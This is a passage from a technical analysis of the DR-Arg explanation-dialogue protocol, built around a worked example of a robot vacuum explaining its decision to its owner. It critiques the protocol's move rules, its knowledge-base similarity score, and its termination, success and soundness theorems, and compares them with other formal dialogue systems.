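| 3 | Explainee, refute(c) | ⟨{e, e→¬c}, ¬c⟩ | She objects that cleaning is due, so it should leave the dock. |
| 4 | Explainer, refute(e) | ⟨{d, d→¬e}, ¬e⟩ | Roomie replies that the floor is clean, so no cleaning is due. |
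| 5 | Explainee, query(d) | None | She asks why it takes the floor to be clean. |
| 6 | Explainer, support(d) | ⟨{f, f→d}, d⟩ | Roomie cites the round it finished this afternoon. |
| 7 | Explainee, refute(f) | ⟨{g, a, g∧a→¬f}, ¬f⟩ | She objects that the sofa bed and the guests would have prevented that. |
| 8 | Explainer, understand | None | Roomie has nothing to add. |
| 9 | Explainee, understand | None | She has nothing to add, and the dialogue ends. |

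Move 3 is possible because KB_E entails ¬c. The owner had a reason to expect the opposite decision, and the protocol lets her state it as soon as she hears Roomie's reason. Roomie then attacks her premise e rather than her claim ¬c, because it has already used its only argument for c and the protocol doesn't let it repeat an argument.

Every formula the explainee queries joins the topic of the dialogue, so her request for detail in move 5 expands the topic from {c} to {c, d}. The dialogue now succeeds only if her updated knowledge base entails both.

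Move 7 depends on borrowing. KB_E does not contain the fact that guests are staying, so the owner cannot argue against f on her own. She takes a from Roomie's first answer and uses it to argue against a later one. The example in the 2023 version had i→¬f instead of g∧a→¬f, so the explainee could refute f without borrowing anything.

By the end, all seven formulas in KB_R and all four in KB_E are on record. Nobody has conceded, and the owner's objection to f remains unanswered. This is an acceptable ending in DR-Arg, whose goal is understanding rather than agreement.

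### Where the example departs from its own rules

Taken literally, the preconditions don't allow the last two moves. At move 8 the explainer may say "understand" only if it has no refutation left, but it can still refute ¬f, the claim of move 7, with ⟨{f}, f⟩. This meets all four conditions for an argument, and its premise contradicts the premises of move 7. The explainer used f as a premise in move 6 but has never given this argument. In the story, Roomie could insist that it finished its round.

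At move 9 the explainee declares that she has no questions left, but she still has six. She can query a because it is a premise of move 2, she has never asked about it, and KB_E doesn't entail it. The same is true of b, f and all three of the explainer's conditionals.

Moves 5 and 6 satisfy the preconditions but break the rules for choosing between moves. At move 5 the explainee could refute ¬e with ⟨{e}, e⟩, and her strategy puts refuting before asking. At move 6 the explainer supports d with two premises, but he should choose the shortest argument, which is ⟨{d}, d⟩ because KB_R contains d itself. Under the rules, then, when the owner asks why the floor is clean, Roomie should answer that it is clean, and she couldn't ask again because she has already queried d. Preferring the shortest argument will produce circular answers whenever a knowledge base contains both a fact and the reasons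 for it.

Banning arguments that only restate a premise isn't enough, because a participant can do nearly the same thing by borrowing the other's premises. At move 5, the explainee could take d→¬e from Roomie's last argument, add e, and conclude ¬d, meaning that the floor can't be clean because cleaning is due. At move 8, the explainer could combine f with two of the explainee's premises to conclude ¬g, meaning that the sofa bed can't be out because Roomie finished its round and guests are staying.

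Two further restrictions, neither of which is in the paper, would make all nine moves legal:

- Every supporting argument or refutation must contain at least one premise that neither party has stated before.
- After the opening move, the explainee may query only a premise of the argument that the explainer gave in its last turn.

The first restriction rules out ⟨{e}, e⟩ at move 5 and ⟨{d}, d⟩ at move 6. It also leaves the explainer with nothing to say at move 8, since everything in KB_R is on record by then. At move 7, the refutation in the example ties at three premises with one that combines f, g and g∧a→¬f to conclude ¬a, and either would be legal. The second restriction allows move 9, because the explainer's last turn contained no argument to ask about. Without this restriction, the explainee would ask her six remaining questions, the explainer would pass each time, and the dialogue would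 end at move 21.

This repair assumes that a refutation of γ is an argument for ¬γ, as it is throughout the example. Under DR-Arg's broader definition of a counterargument, the explainee could get around the first restriction at move 5 by adding the irrelevant premise g and claiming e∧g.

Both restrictions have drawbacks. The first would stop a party from pointing out a contradiction between earlier statements, one of the techniques Vasileiou and colleagues want the parties to use. The second would stop the owner from going back to ask why quiet mode is on. A simpler change would be to let either party say "understand" at any time. People in the user study had roughly this freedom, since they could end the interaction when they chose. This change would make moves 8 and 9 legal, but it wouldn't fix moves 5 and 6.

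This matters to anyone who wants to program the protocol, though it doesn't undermine the basic idea. Dialogues in the 2023 simulations ran from 5 to 155 moves, and such lengths depend heavily on whether the program counts a restated premise as a new argument.

### The same topic under two older protocols

To show what DR-Arg adds, Vasileiou and colleagues run topic c with the same knowledge bases through a persuasion protocol and an information-seeking protocol. Both protocols come from Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues* and a later paper. In these protocols, an agent's attitude determines which moves it can make, given the arguments it can build. In the comparison, a confident agent asserts anything it can argue for, and a cautious agent accepts a statement only if it can't build a counterargument.

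The explainer opens the persuasion dialogue by asserting c, and the explainee asserts ¬c. The explainer challenges ¬c, demanding grounds for it, and the explainee asserts e and e→¬c. The explainer asserts ¬e, and she asserts e again. When the explainer challenges e, she can only back it with e itself. Vasileiou and colleagues interpret this as the point where the explainer concedes, though the table shows no such move.

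The explainer gives no reasons in those eight moves. It asserts c and ¬e, but the explainee responds to each by asserting the opposite instead of asking why, so the explainer never mentions any of the seven formulas in KB_R. The owner learns that Roomie is staying in its dock and assumes no cleaning is due, but she hears nothing about guests, quiet mode or the afternoon's round.

Some of this contrast comes from the explainee's choice of moves. If she challenged c before contradicting it, the explainer would have to state its grounds for c. The stalemate over e is also less specific to persuasion than it looks, because DR-Arg also lets her insist on e at move 5. But two differences remain. A DR-Arg dialogue always opens with a query, and the explainer's strategy puts support first, so its reasons for c are on record before she can object. And if she restated e, the dialogue could continue,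 because the explainer would still have another argument for ¬e, with premises f, f→d and d→¬e.

The information-seeking dialogue takes seven moves and has the opposite gap, since the explainee can't present a counterargument. She asks about c, the explainer asserts it, and she challenges it. The explainer then asserts a, b and a∧b→c, and she accepts them one at a time. Vasileiou and colleagues write that she has no opportunity to challenge the explainer's assertions, which is a little too strong, since she does challenge c.

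She accepts each of the three premises because KB_E gives her no argument against it, but together they entail c, while KB_E entails ¬c. She therefore accepts a complete case for a decision that she still has reason to think the explainer would reject, and neither party notices the conflict. The explainer has no reason to mention that the floor is clean, because it never learns that she assumed cleaning was due. If she could use the premises she had just accepted, the conflict would appear at the last step, since a, b, e and e→¬c together contradict a∧b→c.

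### From "agree-to-disagree" to "understand"

In the 2023 version, the closing move had the same preconditions but was called "agree-to-disagree". Vasileiou and colleagues avoided "agree" and "accept" because each party only has to acknowledge what the other has said and understand its perspective. They gave the same reason for the name "understand" in 2024.

The old name suits the end of the nine-move example, where the owner still has an objection that Roomie hasn't answered. It is a poor fit for dialogues where the explainee merely lacked some information and accepted it when she heard it, because she has nothing to disagree about.

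The new name fits both cases, but a dialogue that ends with "understand" isn't evidence that anyone understood. A party says "understand" because it has run out of questions and counterarguments, which could also happen if it hasn't followed a single answer. The explainer says it too, although DR-Arg never changes KB_R or checks what the explainer has taken from the exchange. To test for understanding, researchers have to examine the explainee's updated knowledge base or, with real people, ask comprehension questions, as Vasileiou and colleagues did in their user study.

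### Fixed roles, perfect communication and no personalisation

Only the explainee can query and only the explainer can support. Vasileiou and colleagues consider this restriction reasonable given the dialogue's purpose and leave relaxing it to future work. At move 4, it prevents Roomie from asking why the owner thinks cleaning is due, so Roomie contradicts her claim instead. She may be thinking of a drink that someone spilled an hour ago, but Roomie would find out only if she used the spill in a later counterargument.

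Another acknowledged limitation is that DR-Arg assumes seamless communication through well-defined moves, while real conversations involve misunderstanding and uncertainty. It has no move for asking what an argument means, since the owner can use a query only to ask why the explainer holds a premise. If she thinks "quiet mode" is a setting on her phone, the protocol still records Roomie's argument and continues as if she had understood it.

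The third limitation Vasileiou and colleagues admit is that the system doesn't adapt to a user's beliefs and preferences. Two people who make the same moves get the same arguments, shortest first, even if one of them would find a longer argument easier to follow. The obvious change would be for the cost function to estimate how hard a particular person would find each argument, instead of counting premises. But that would require a model of the person, and they designed the dialogue so that the explainer could start without one.

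## How the person's knowledge is updated and understanding is measured

When a DR-Arg dialogue ends, the explainee has a record of everything the explainer argued, but her knowledge base has not changed. Vasileiou and colleagues then update it one argument at a time and measure how close it has come to the explainer's.

### Adding premises and removing conflicts

For an argument A with premises PR(A), the updated knowledge base is

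KB_E′ = (KB_E ∪ PR(A)) \ M

where M is a set of the explainee's old formulas, none of them in PR(A), whose removal makes the result consistent. M must be minimal, which means that removing only part of it would leave a contradiction. If the new premises conflict with nothing, M is empty. The explainer's premises always stay, as they do in the earlier one-shot update in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*.

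The explainee adds the explainer's arguments to her knowledge base, starting with the most recent and working backwards, and stops once the knowledge base entails every decision in the topic. Vasileiou and colleagues have her stop early because she may not need all the arguments. However, the explainer gives the argument for the opening decision first, so she adds it last. She therefore has to add every argument unless the later ones happen to entail that decision on their own.

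This is what happens in the nine-move example, where Roomie explains why it is staying in its dock (c) and why it takes the floor to be clean (d). Its three arguments, at moves 2, 4 and 6, contain all seven formulas in KB_R, and its owner eventually adds them all. If she worked forwards, she could stop after two arguments. She would get c from move 2, once she gave up the assumption that cleaning is due (e), and d from move 4. But she would still believe that the sofa bed is out (g) and that Roomie can't have finished a round with the sofa bed out and guests staying (g∧a→¬f). Since she has just learned about the guests (a), she would conclude that Roomie denies finishing its round, although it told her the opposite at move 6. Working backwards takes longer but avoids this mistake.

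The timing of the update affects the argumentation under Vasileiou and colleagues' own preconditions, although they write that it doesn't and place the update after the dialogue for simplicity. Suppose the owner updates as soon as she hears move 2, adding a, b and a∧b→c and giving up either e or e→¬c. Her knowledge base then entails all of Roomie's premises, so she can't query them, and it is consistent with them, so she can't refute them. She must say "understand" at move 3. The same would happen in any DR-Arg dialogue in which the explainee updates on the first answer before replying to it.

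### Scoring the similarity of two knowledge bases

Vasileiou and colleagues approximate the explainee's understanding by the similarity between KB_E and KB_R. They use the Sørensen-Dice index, which dates from the 1940s and comes from ecology. It divides twice the number of items that two sets share by the sum of their sizes, so it is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The score Σ combines two such indices:

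Σ = w · 2|KB_E ∩ KB_R| / (|KB_E| + |KB_R|) + (1 − w) · 2|B_E ∩ B_R| / (|B_E| + |B_R|)

The first part compares the formulas themselves. The second compares the backbones B_E and B_R, which are the sets of literals (basic statements or their negations) that each knowledge base entails. The weight w, between 0 and 1, determines how much each part counts.

In the example, KB_R has seven formulas and entails six literals: a, b, c, d, ¬e and f. KB_E starts with four formulas and entails e, ¬c and g, so the two knowledge bases share nothing. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the update rule gives these scores:

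| Argument added | Old formula removed | Formulas | Literals | Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 2·0/(4+7) = 0 | 2·0/(3+6) = 0 | 0 |
| Move 6: f, f→d | None | 2·2/(6+7) ≈ 0.31 | 2·2/(6+6) ≈ 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Move 4: d, d→¬e | e | 2·4/(7+7) ≈ 0.57 | 2·3/(5+6) ≈ 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Move 2: a, b, a∧b→c | g∧a→¬f | 2·7/(9+7) ≈ 0.88 | 2·6/(7+6) ≈ 0.92 | 0.90 |

Vasileiou and colleagues also arrive at 0.90, but they remove g∧a→¬f one update earlier, together with e. This raises the score after the second update to 0.61. It also breaks the minimality condition, because removing e alone would restore consistency at that point. The conflict with g∧a→¬f appears only when the owner adds a.

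Following the rule strictly temporarily gives the owner a wrong picture of what Roomie believes. After the first two updates, her picture includes the sofa bed and the finished round but not the guests. She must conclude from these and g∧a→¬f that Roomie thinks no guests are staying, even though it mentioned them in its first answer. The third update corrects this.

### The one-shot figure

For comparison, Vasileiou and colleagues give a one-shot explanation of c a score of 0.50. That explanation adds a, b and a∧b→c and removes e, which leaves the owner with six formulas:

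{e→¬c, g, g∧a→¬f, a, b, a∧b→c}

Three of the formulas are in KB_R, so the formula part is 2·3/(6+7) ≈ 0.46. If the knowledge base entails five literals (a, b, c, g and ¬f), three of which KB_R also entails, the literal part is 2·3/(5+6) ≈ 0.55, and the score, which is the average of the two parts, is 0.50.

But the owner's knowledge base also entails a sixth literal, ¬e, because she has kept e→¬c and now accepts c. KB_R entails ¬e too, so the literal part is 2·4/(6+6) ≈ 0.67, and the score is about 0.56.

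The comparison is also uneven because the one-shot explanation covers only c, while the dialogue covers c and d. Adding d to the one-shot explanation would make both decisions follow and raise its score to (8/14 + 10/13)/2 ≈ 0.67. The dialogue would still score higher, but its lead would shrink from 0.40 to 0.23.

### Choosing what to remove

At the last update in the table, the owner could keep g∧a→¬f and give up g instead. Both removals are minimal, and both give a score of 0.90, even though they leave her with different beliefs about Roomie. In one case she thinks Roomie believes the sofa bed is out, and in the other she thinks Roomie believes it is put away. Both are wrong, because KB_R contains nothing about the sofa bed.

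The choice can affect the score in other cases. If the one-shot explanation removed e→¬c rather than e, it would score 0.48 instead of 0.56.

Minimal removals can also differ in size. Suppose someone assumes that Roomie is charged, that a charged Roomie is online, and that a charged Roomie is cleaning. Roomie then tells her that it is neither online nor cleaning. She can resolve the conflict by giving up either the assumption that Roomie is charged or both rules. Each option is minimal because removing only part of it would leave a contradiction.

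Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, studied which beliefs people give up when those beliefs conflict. In a typical problem, participants read that worried people find it hard to concentrate and that a particular person was worried, then that this person could concentrate. In the first experiment, 62 participants explained nine such conflicts, and 83 per cent of the classifiable explanations changed or rejected a rule rather than a fact. In the second, 60 participants read explanations from the first and said how they would revise the original statements. About 86 per cent of the classifiable revisions were what the researchers called non-minimal, mostly changes to rules. The explanations may have encouraged this, because they all gave reasons a rule might fail, such as that some worried people have good coping strategies.

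Neither result contradicts DR-Arg's update, which treats removing one rule as no less minimal than removing one fact. The third experiment, a better test, replaced each general rule with several rules about particular cases, and 67 per cent of the classifiable revisions changed more statements than consistency required. Where one change would have been enough, participants made an average of 2.14 in the simpler problems and 2.87 in the harder ones. The extra changes are sensible if the explanation casts doubt on the general rule behind all the cases, but a minimal update would change only the case in dispute. A real explainee may therefore give up more of her old beliefs than DR-Arg's update would remove. But the experiments concerned beliefs about the world, and people may revise their guesses about a robot differently.

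Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, propose an update without the minimality condition. The update adds the explanation to the person's knowledge, then removes a set of formulas picked by a selection function. The function can pick any set, including one that contains parts of the explanation, as long as removing it restores consistency and the result still entails the fact that needed explaining. This allows the larger revisions that people make, but someone still has to specify which set the function picks.

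### What a high score can miss

Vasileiou and colleagues postulate that understanding is likely to improve as the two knowledge bases become more similar. The score counts every formula equally, however, and a decision may depend on only a few of them. Three constructed explainees show the difference:

| What the explainee holds | Σ | Entails c? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in KB_R except a∧b→c | 0.92 | No |
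| Only a, b and a∧b→c | 0.63 | Yes |
| Only the six literals a, b, c, d, ¬e and f | 0.81 | Yes |

The first knows nearly everything in Roomie's model, except that guests and quiet mode together are a reason to stay in the dock. She can't explain the decision, yet she scores higher than the owner does after a successful dialogue. The second knows the complete reason but scores much lower.

The score also depends on how much else the explainer knows. If KB_R contained 93 more facts about brush speeds and floor plans, the same dialogue would leave the owner with the same understanding of c and d, but her final score would be about 0.12.

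Entailment, which DR-Arg uses to define success, is closer to what an explanation should achieve. Vasileiou and Yeoh also define understanding as entailment, on the grounds that a person understands a fact if she can produce an explanation for it. But entailment is too weak to guarantee that she can. The third explainee's knowledge base entails c only because it contains c, so if someone asks her why Roomie is staying in its dock, she can only repeat that it is. A stricter test would check whether she can derive c from Roomie's reasons without using c itself as a premise.

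The score is still useful in simulations, where it shows how much of the explainer's knowledge has reached the explainee. It would have revealed the mistake in the forward update, which leaves the owner at 0.72. But it can't replace testing people. Vasileiou and colleagues measured their human participants' understanding with four multiple-choice questions, but didn't check whether the similarity score would have predicted the answers.

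### When the agent is wrong

The update makes the explainee adopt the explainer's premises whether or not they are true. Suppose the owner knows that the sofa bed was out all afternoon and that Roomie could not have finished its round. She has a good argument against f, and Roomie doesn't answer it. The update still adds f to her knowledge base and removes part of her argument.

Vasileiou and colleagues answer that KB_E is only her model of Roomie, so she can add f to it and still believe that f is false. This is a good defence of the update, because Roomie is normally the best source on what its own records contain, and its statements should override her guesses about them.

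The defence works less well for the dialogue. At move 7, the owner argues against f immediately after Roomie tells her f. If her argument is about what Roomie holds, it is mistaken. It makes sense only as an argument that the round didn't happen or that Roomie's position is incoherent. In DR-Arg, her formulas therefore have to be views about the house when she objects and guesses about Roomie when she updates. A separate knowledge base for her own beliefs would resolve this, because she could draw objections from it and record Roomie's answers in KB_E.

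The user study has the same ambiguity. For the group that received a one-shot explanation, the researchers assumed that the human model consisted of the information in the introduction, such as the fact that the cable was securely connected. These were facts about the situation, and participants had no particular reason to think that Roomie knew them all. The researchers then tested whether participants understood why Roomie had no internet connection, not why Roomie thought it had none. Roomie's account was correct in the scenario, so the two questions had the same answer. The study therefore can't show whether people come to understand an agent they believe is wrong, which is the case the authors' defence is about.

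The defence doesn't help to correct the agent either, because KB_R never changes. Even if her objection at move 7 is good, Roomie can rely on f again tomorrow.

Updating Roomie the same way wouldn't solve the problem. If Roomie added the premises of her objection at move 3, e and e→¬c, and removed whatever conflicted with them, KB_R would entail ¬c. Her updated knowledge base entails c, so the two would have swapped positions on c.

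An explainer that learns from objections must be able to reject some of them. The encyclopedia entry *Logic of Belief Revision* uses the term "non-prioritized" for models that reject some inputs. Vasileiou and Yeoh discuss one such operator, by Falappa, Kern-Isberner and Simari, which can reject an explanation along with the fact it was meant to explain. With such an operator, Roomie could check the sofa bed before deciding whether to give up f. Giving up f wouldn't change tonight's decision, because Roomie's argument for staying in its dock uses only the guests and quiet mode.

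## What the theorems on termination, success and soundness guarantee

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every DR-Arg dialogue ends and that every dialogue that ends is successful. Both theorems are true once some gaps in the proofs are closed, but they guarantee less than they seem to. Neither depends on whether the explainer's case holds up against the explainee's objections. Researchers on other dialogue systems often aim for soundness, which does depend on this. A dialogue is sound if its outcome agrees with the acceptability of the arguments the parties could build.

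### Every dialogue ends

The proof of termination has to rule out dialogues that get stuck and dialogues that go on forever. A dialogue cannot get stuck because a party may make the "understand" move exactly when it has no other, so there is always at least one legal move.

We can prove that every dialogue ends by counting only the explainee's turns. Each turn except the last uses up a question or a refutation that she can't use again. If Q questions and F refutations are available to her over the whole dialogue, it ends after at most 2(Q + F) + 1 moves. This proof is safer than the one by Vasileiou and colleagues, who argue that finite knowledge bases allow only a limited number of moves and that the parties can't repeat them. That isn't quite right, since the explainer may say "understand" any number of times.

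Q is finite, because she can ask only about the opening decision and the premises the explainer has used, all of which come from the two knowledge bases, but F may be infinite. In the nine-move example, where Roomie explains why it is staying in its dock (c), the owner objects with ⟨{e, e→¬c}, ¬c⟩. The same premises entail ¬c ∧ ¬c, ¬c ∧ ¬c ∧ ¬c and so on. Each of these formulas gives a different argument that meets DR-Arg's four conditions. Each argument is also a counterargument to Roomie's first answer, because only the premises have to clash. The owner's strategy is to refute whenever she can, so she would restate one objection in longer and longer forms, and the dialogue would never end.

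The theorem therefore needs a restriction on claims. The simplest is that a refutation of γ must have ¬γ as its claim, with double negations cancelled. Every claim is then the opening decision, a formula from one of the knowledge bases, or the negation of one of these, so the number of arguments is finite. Vasileiou and colleagues' solver-based search starts from a given claim, so their program probably works this way already.

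A finite dialogue can still be enormously long. Suppose the owner's knowledge base contains pᵢ, qᵢ, pᵢ → sᵢ and qᵢ → sᵢ for each i from 1 to 20, as well as s₁ ∧ … ∧ s₂₀ → ¬c. She thinks Roomie would leave its dock if twenty conditions held, and she has two separate reasons to think each one holds. These are only 81 formulas, but each way of choosing one reason per condition gives a different argument for ¬c, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, arguments. She is not allowed to say "understand" until she has used them all. With Roomie's replies, the dialogue runs to more than two million moves.

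Nothing like this happened in the 2024 simulations, where the average length never exceeded 556 moves, even with 800,000 formulas. But those knowledge bases were random, and handwritten ones may well list several reasons for the same thing. Letting the explainee stop whenever she likes would avoid the problem in practice.

### Every dialogue that ends succeeds

A dialogue is successful if updating KB_E with some of the explainer's arguments makes it entail the opening decision and everything the explainee queried later. Vasileiou and colleagues' proof has three steps:

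1. KB_R entails the decision φ, so it contains an argument for φ.
2. By the end of the dialogue, the explainer's commitment store contains the arguments it has given, and these come from KB_R.
3. The update keeps the explainer's premises, so KB_E will entail φ once the explainee has added enough of them. At worst, she adds the whole store.

Move 2 guarantees that her updated knowledge base will entail the opening decision φ, whatever either party says afterwards. At that move, the explainer has to answer the first question with an argument ⟨Γ, φ⟩, whose premises Γ entail φ. The update never removes Γ, and in classical logic adding formulas can't undo an entailment.

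Later questions are settled even sooner, because the explainee may query only a premise of an argument that the explainer has already given. If she adds that argument, her knowledge base contains the premise and therefore entails it. In the example, Roomie uses d (the floor is clean) as a premise at move 4 and the owner asks about it at move 5, so the condition for d is met before Roomie answers.

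So the theorem doesn't show that the exchange after move 2 adds anything, since it would also hold for a protocol with one question and one answer. Move 2 contains exactly the three formulas that Vasileiou and colleagues' one-shot explanation of c adds, so the two methods are equally successful for c. The full dialogue has a higher similarity score, 0.90 against 0.56, but this was calculated for one example, and no theorem guarantees it elsewhere. Every finished dialogue succeeds, so a designer can't use success to tell a good dialogue from a bad one.

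The proof also has a gap at step 2. Supporting arguments come from KB_R, but the explainer's refutations may also use the explainee's premises. After move 7, Roomie could combine its own premise f (it finished its round) with the owner's premises g and g∧a→¬f to conclude ¬a (no guests are staying). This contradicts Roomie's first answer, but the protocol allows it because a is a premise of the owner's last argument and the refutation is new. The store then contains a, f, g and g∧a→¬f, which can't all be true, so an update that has to keep every premise in the store has no consistent result.

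The theorem still holds because its definition of success requires only some of the explainer's arguments. The explainee can't query a premise that came from her own knowledge base, so everything she asks about comes from KB_R. The explainer's strategy puts support first, so the explainer answers each question with an argument from KB_R unless it has already given every such argument. One of these arguments for each question is enough, and their premises are consistent together because KB_R is consistent. The procedure that Vasileiou and colleagues describe is less safe because the explainee adds the most recent arguments first, so she could reach the contradiction before she reaches the first answer.

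Vasileiou and colleagues also assume that the explainee is a rational agent who wants to understand the explainer and incorporates its arguments into KB_E. They define success by what that update would produce, and no move in the protocol tests whether she has made it. The theorem therefore concerns what she could work out from the record, and a dialogue can count as successful even if she stops paying attention after move 2.

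### Dialogues that can fail

Success is more informative in Fan and Toni's dialogues, because some of them fail. Two agents contribute rules, assumptions and contraries, and everything they utter forms a single ABA framework. A dialogue is successful if its claim is acceptable in that framework, which Fan and Toni define in three ways:

- It is a-successful if the claim follows from an admissible set of assumptions.
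- It is g-successful if the claim follows from the grounded set.
- It is i-successful if the claim follows from an ideal set, which is an admissible set contained in every preferred set.

Every g-successful dialogue is i-successful, and every i-successful dialogue is a-successful, but the reverse doesn't hold. For example, if two agents state a pair of assumptions that are each other's contraries, each assumption is admissible, but neither is grounded or ideal.

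The agents could check all this after the dialogue by computing the relevant sets. Fan and Toni's theorems instead give conditions on the dialogue itself. As the agents talk, their utterances build a debate tree, in which a proponent defends the claim and an opponent attacks it. These are roles, and one agent may contribute to both. The claim is guaranteed to be grounded if the dialogue meets the following conditions:

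- No assumption is also the conclusion of a rule.
- Every contribution extends an argument, identifies an assumption or starts an attack on one.
- If the rules allow the agents to use something they have already said at another point in the tree, they have done so.
- The proponent has the last word, with its own arguments complete and every complete opposing argument answered.
- The proponent never relies on an assumption that it attacks in the opponent's arguments.
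- The proponent pursues one line of support and gives one reply to each opposing argument.

Fan and Toni also have the agents finish building an argument before anyone attacks it, but mainly because this simplifies the proofs.

The agents can save effort by not repeating an attack on an assumption they have already dealt with, but this weakens the guarantee from grounded to admissible. Every line of attack and counterattack would otherwise have to end, whereas the shortcut lets the agents stop partway through a cycle, as when two assumptions attack each other indefinitely. To guarantee that the claim is ideal, they must also check that none of the opponent's arguments belongs to an admissible set. Similar theorems cover dialogues that explore several lines of support. For the grounded and admissible cases, only one part of the dialogue has to meet the conditions, provided that the whole dialogue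 explores every permitted use of its contents.

All these results concern what the agents have said, but agents may withhold information or even make up rules. In Fan and Toni's main example, based on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, two jurors discuss whether a boy accused of murder is innocent. They discount the first witness because the second contradicts the first one's account, and they discount the second because of poor eyesight. The claim that the boy is innocent comes out as grounded, but neither juror objects that a witness with poor eyesight is a weak basis for discounting the other. If the jurors had made discounting the first witness depend on the assumption that the second is believable, the first witness's testimony would stand and the claim of innocence would fail.

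### Winning a dispute and deserving to win it

In persuasion, soundness connects winning with having the better case. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) treats each move after the first as either attacking or surrendering to an earlier move by the other party. Each move is "in" or "out", and its status can change as the dialogue continues. The parties' arguments also form a graph, and Prakken studies when the opening move's status matches the result of applying grounded semantics to that graph.

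In the example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga replies that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul objects that newspapers are unreliable about technology. Olga then argues that the car isn't safe because its maximum speed is very high. Paul hasn't answered this last argument, so the arguments so far don't justify his claim, and he should lose if he stops here.

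Prakken's *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation* defines two properties of dispute protocols, soundness and fairness. Roughly, a protocol is sound if a party can win only with a justified claim, and fair if a party with a justified claim is able to win. Prakken finds that some protocols work well while the available information stays fixed but are not sound or fair once it can change. For example, if each party may reply only to the previous move, and Paul mentions the car's top speed late in the conversation, Olga can't go back and use it against his original claim.

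DR-Arg avoids this trap, since either party may refute any of the other's earlier arguments. But it isn't fair to the explainer. Suppose Roomie is staying in its dock because there are guests and quiet mode is on, and separately because its battery is low. It answers the owner's first question by citing the guests and quiet mode, and she replies that the guests have cancelled. Roomie may now contradict her about the guests, but it can't mention the battery. The protocol allows support only in answer to a question, she can't ask about c twice, and the argument about the battery doesn't conflict with anything she has said. Roomie may therefore have a good case for its decision but no opportunity to present it. This matters little if the owner only wants to know one of Roomie's reasons, but more if she wants to know whether the decision was right.

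### Matching dialogue to a logic

van Berkel and colleagues state the requirement that a dialogue should meet if it is to support joint reasoning. A claim should win exactly when it is a consequence of what the parties have said, according to a chosen non-monotonic logic, meaning a logic in which new information can remove old conclusions. This is stricter than soundness alone, because it also requires completeness: every such consequence must be able to win.

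The logic used is Preferred Subtheories, which handles conflicting formulas by ranking them. A preferred subtheory is a consistent set that contains as many of the top-ranked formulas as possible, then as many as possible of the next rank, and so on. The same ranked formulas can have several preferred subtheories. A credulous consequence follows from at least one of them, and a sceptical consequence follows from all of them.

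Van Berkel and colleagues relate these consequences to Dialectical Cl-Arg, their version of classical argumentation in which a speaker may suppose an opponent's premises for the sake of argument. They prove that the credulous consequences match preferred semantics exactly. For sceptical consequences, they use grounded semantics and prove only soundness, giving a counterexample to completeness. In a dialogue based on the grounded result, a win would therefore show that the claim follows from every preferred subtheory, but a claim that does follow might still not win.

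Their example of a university's conference budget shows how supposing a premise can get a conclusion accepted. The budget rules out attending both A and B. Attending both would also make it impossible to attend C, which ranks below them. There are two preferred subtheories, one with A and one with B, and C belongs to both. Yet standard classical argumentation doesn't accept C under grounded semantics. The objection to C relies on attending both A and B. To answer it, one has to assume A and argue against B, or assume B and argue against A, and these two answers defeat each other. In Dialectical Cl-Arg, C's defender only supposes A, because the objector is already committed to it, and shows that the budget then excludes B. An opponent can't attack a supposition, so C is accepted.

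Van Berkel and colleagues present the credulous result as a foundation for dialogues, but a designer would still need a protocol and a proof that its winning claims are the right ones. They chose preferred semantics partly with dialogues in mind. Earlier results for classical argumentation used stable semantics, which requires an account of every argument in the framework. To show that an argument belongs to a preferred extension, the parties need only find an admissible set that contains it.

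### What the nine-move dialogue settles

Suppose someone uses Roomie's dialogue to judge whether staying in the dock is justified, given everything both parties have said. The dialogue contains five arguments. Roomie argues for staying (c) at move 2, and the owner argues at move 3 that Roomie should leave because cleaning is due (e). Roomie then argues at move 4 that no cleaning is due because the floor is clean (d), and at move 6 that the floor is clean because Roomie has finished its round (f). The owner argues at move 7 that Roomie can't have finished its round.

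Only three pairs of moves are jointly inconsistent: 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 6 and 7. In DR-Arg, counterarguments are always mutual, so each of the five arguments has an attacker. The grounded extension starts from arguments that nothing attacks, so it is empty here.

There are four preferred extensions, because a reasoner can accept either moves 2 and 4 or move 3, and either move 6 or move 7:

- moves 2, 4 and 6
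- moves 2, 4 and 7
- moves 3 and 6
- moves 3 and 7

The argument for c is in two of the four extensions, and the argument for ¬c is in the other two. Roomie's decision is therefore credulously but not sceptically justified, yet the dialogue about it counts as successful.

Adding the other arguments the parties could build doesn't help. Each of the eleven formulas in the two knowledge bases belongs to some minimal contradiction, such as {d, d→¬e, e}. Every argument with premises therefore has a counterargument, and the grounded extension contains only arguments for tautologies.

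The result does depend on the direction of the attacks. In ordinary conversation, a reply usually counts against the argument it answers, and the other party has to say something new to hit back. Treating the refutations in this way gives a definite verdict, but the verdict depends on whether Roomie's argument at move 4 needs the grounds it gives for d at move 6:

| How the arguments attack | Grounded extension | Verdict on c |
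|---|---|---|
| Every conflict is mutual | Empty | Undecided |
| Each refutation attacks only the argument it answers, and d stands on its own | Moves 2, 4 and 7 | Justified |
| Each refutation attacks only the argument it answers, and d depends on move 6 | Moves 3 and 7 | Rejected |

In the second row, the owner's objection to f does not affect move 4, so Roomie's answer about the clean floor still defeats her objection to c. In the third, moves 4 and 6 form one longer argument, which fails because nobody answers her objection to f, so her objection to c stands. KB_R contains d as a separate formula, which supports the second row. But when the owner asked why the floor was clean, Roomie answered that it had finished its round. In Prakken's framework, an argument for another argument's premise extends that argument, which makes the third row more natural.

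DR-Arg's definition of success still fits its purpose. The owner is supposed to understand Roomie's perspective, and from that perspective c is justified, because KB_R alone contains no conflict. But the word "successful" is misleading for anyone who wants to know whether the decision still holds after the discussion.

### What an ASPIC+ version would have to prove

Neither of DR-Arg's proofs would carry over to ASPIC+. Even a finite set of rules can produce infinitely many arguments. With the premise p and the defeasible rules p ⇒ q and q ⇒ p, one can derive q from p, then p from q, and so on, and each step gives a new argument. To guarantee termination, a designer could forbid arguments that reach the same conclusion twice along one branch. Strict rules that include all of classical logic would also need a limit, because they again allow endless claims.

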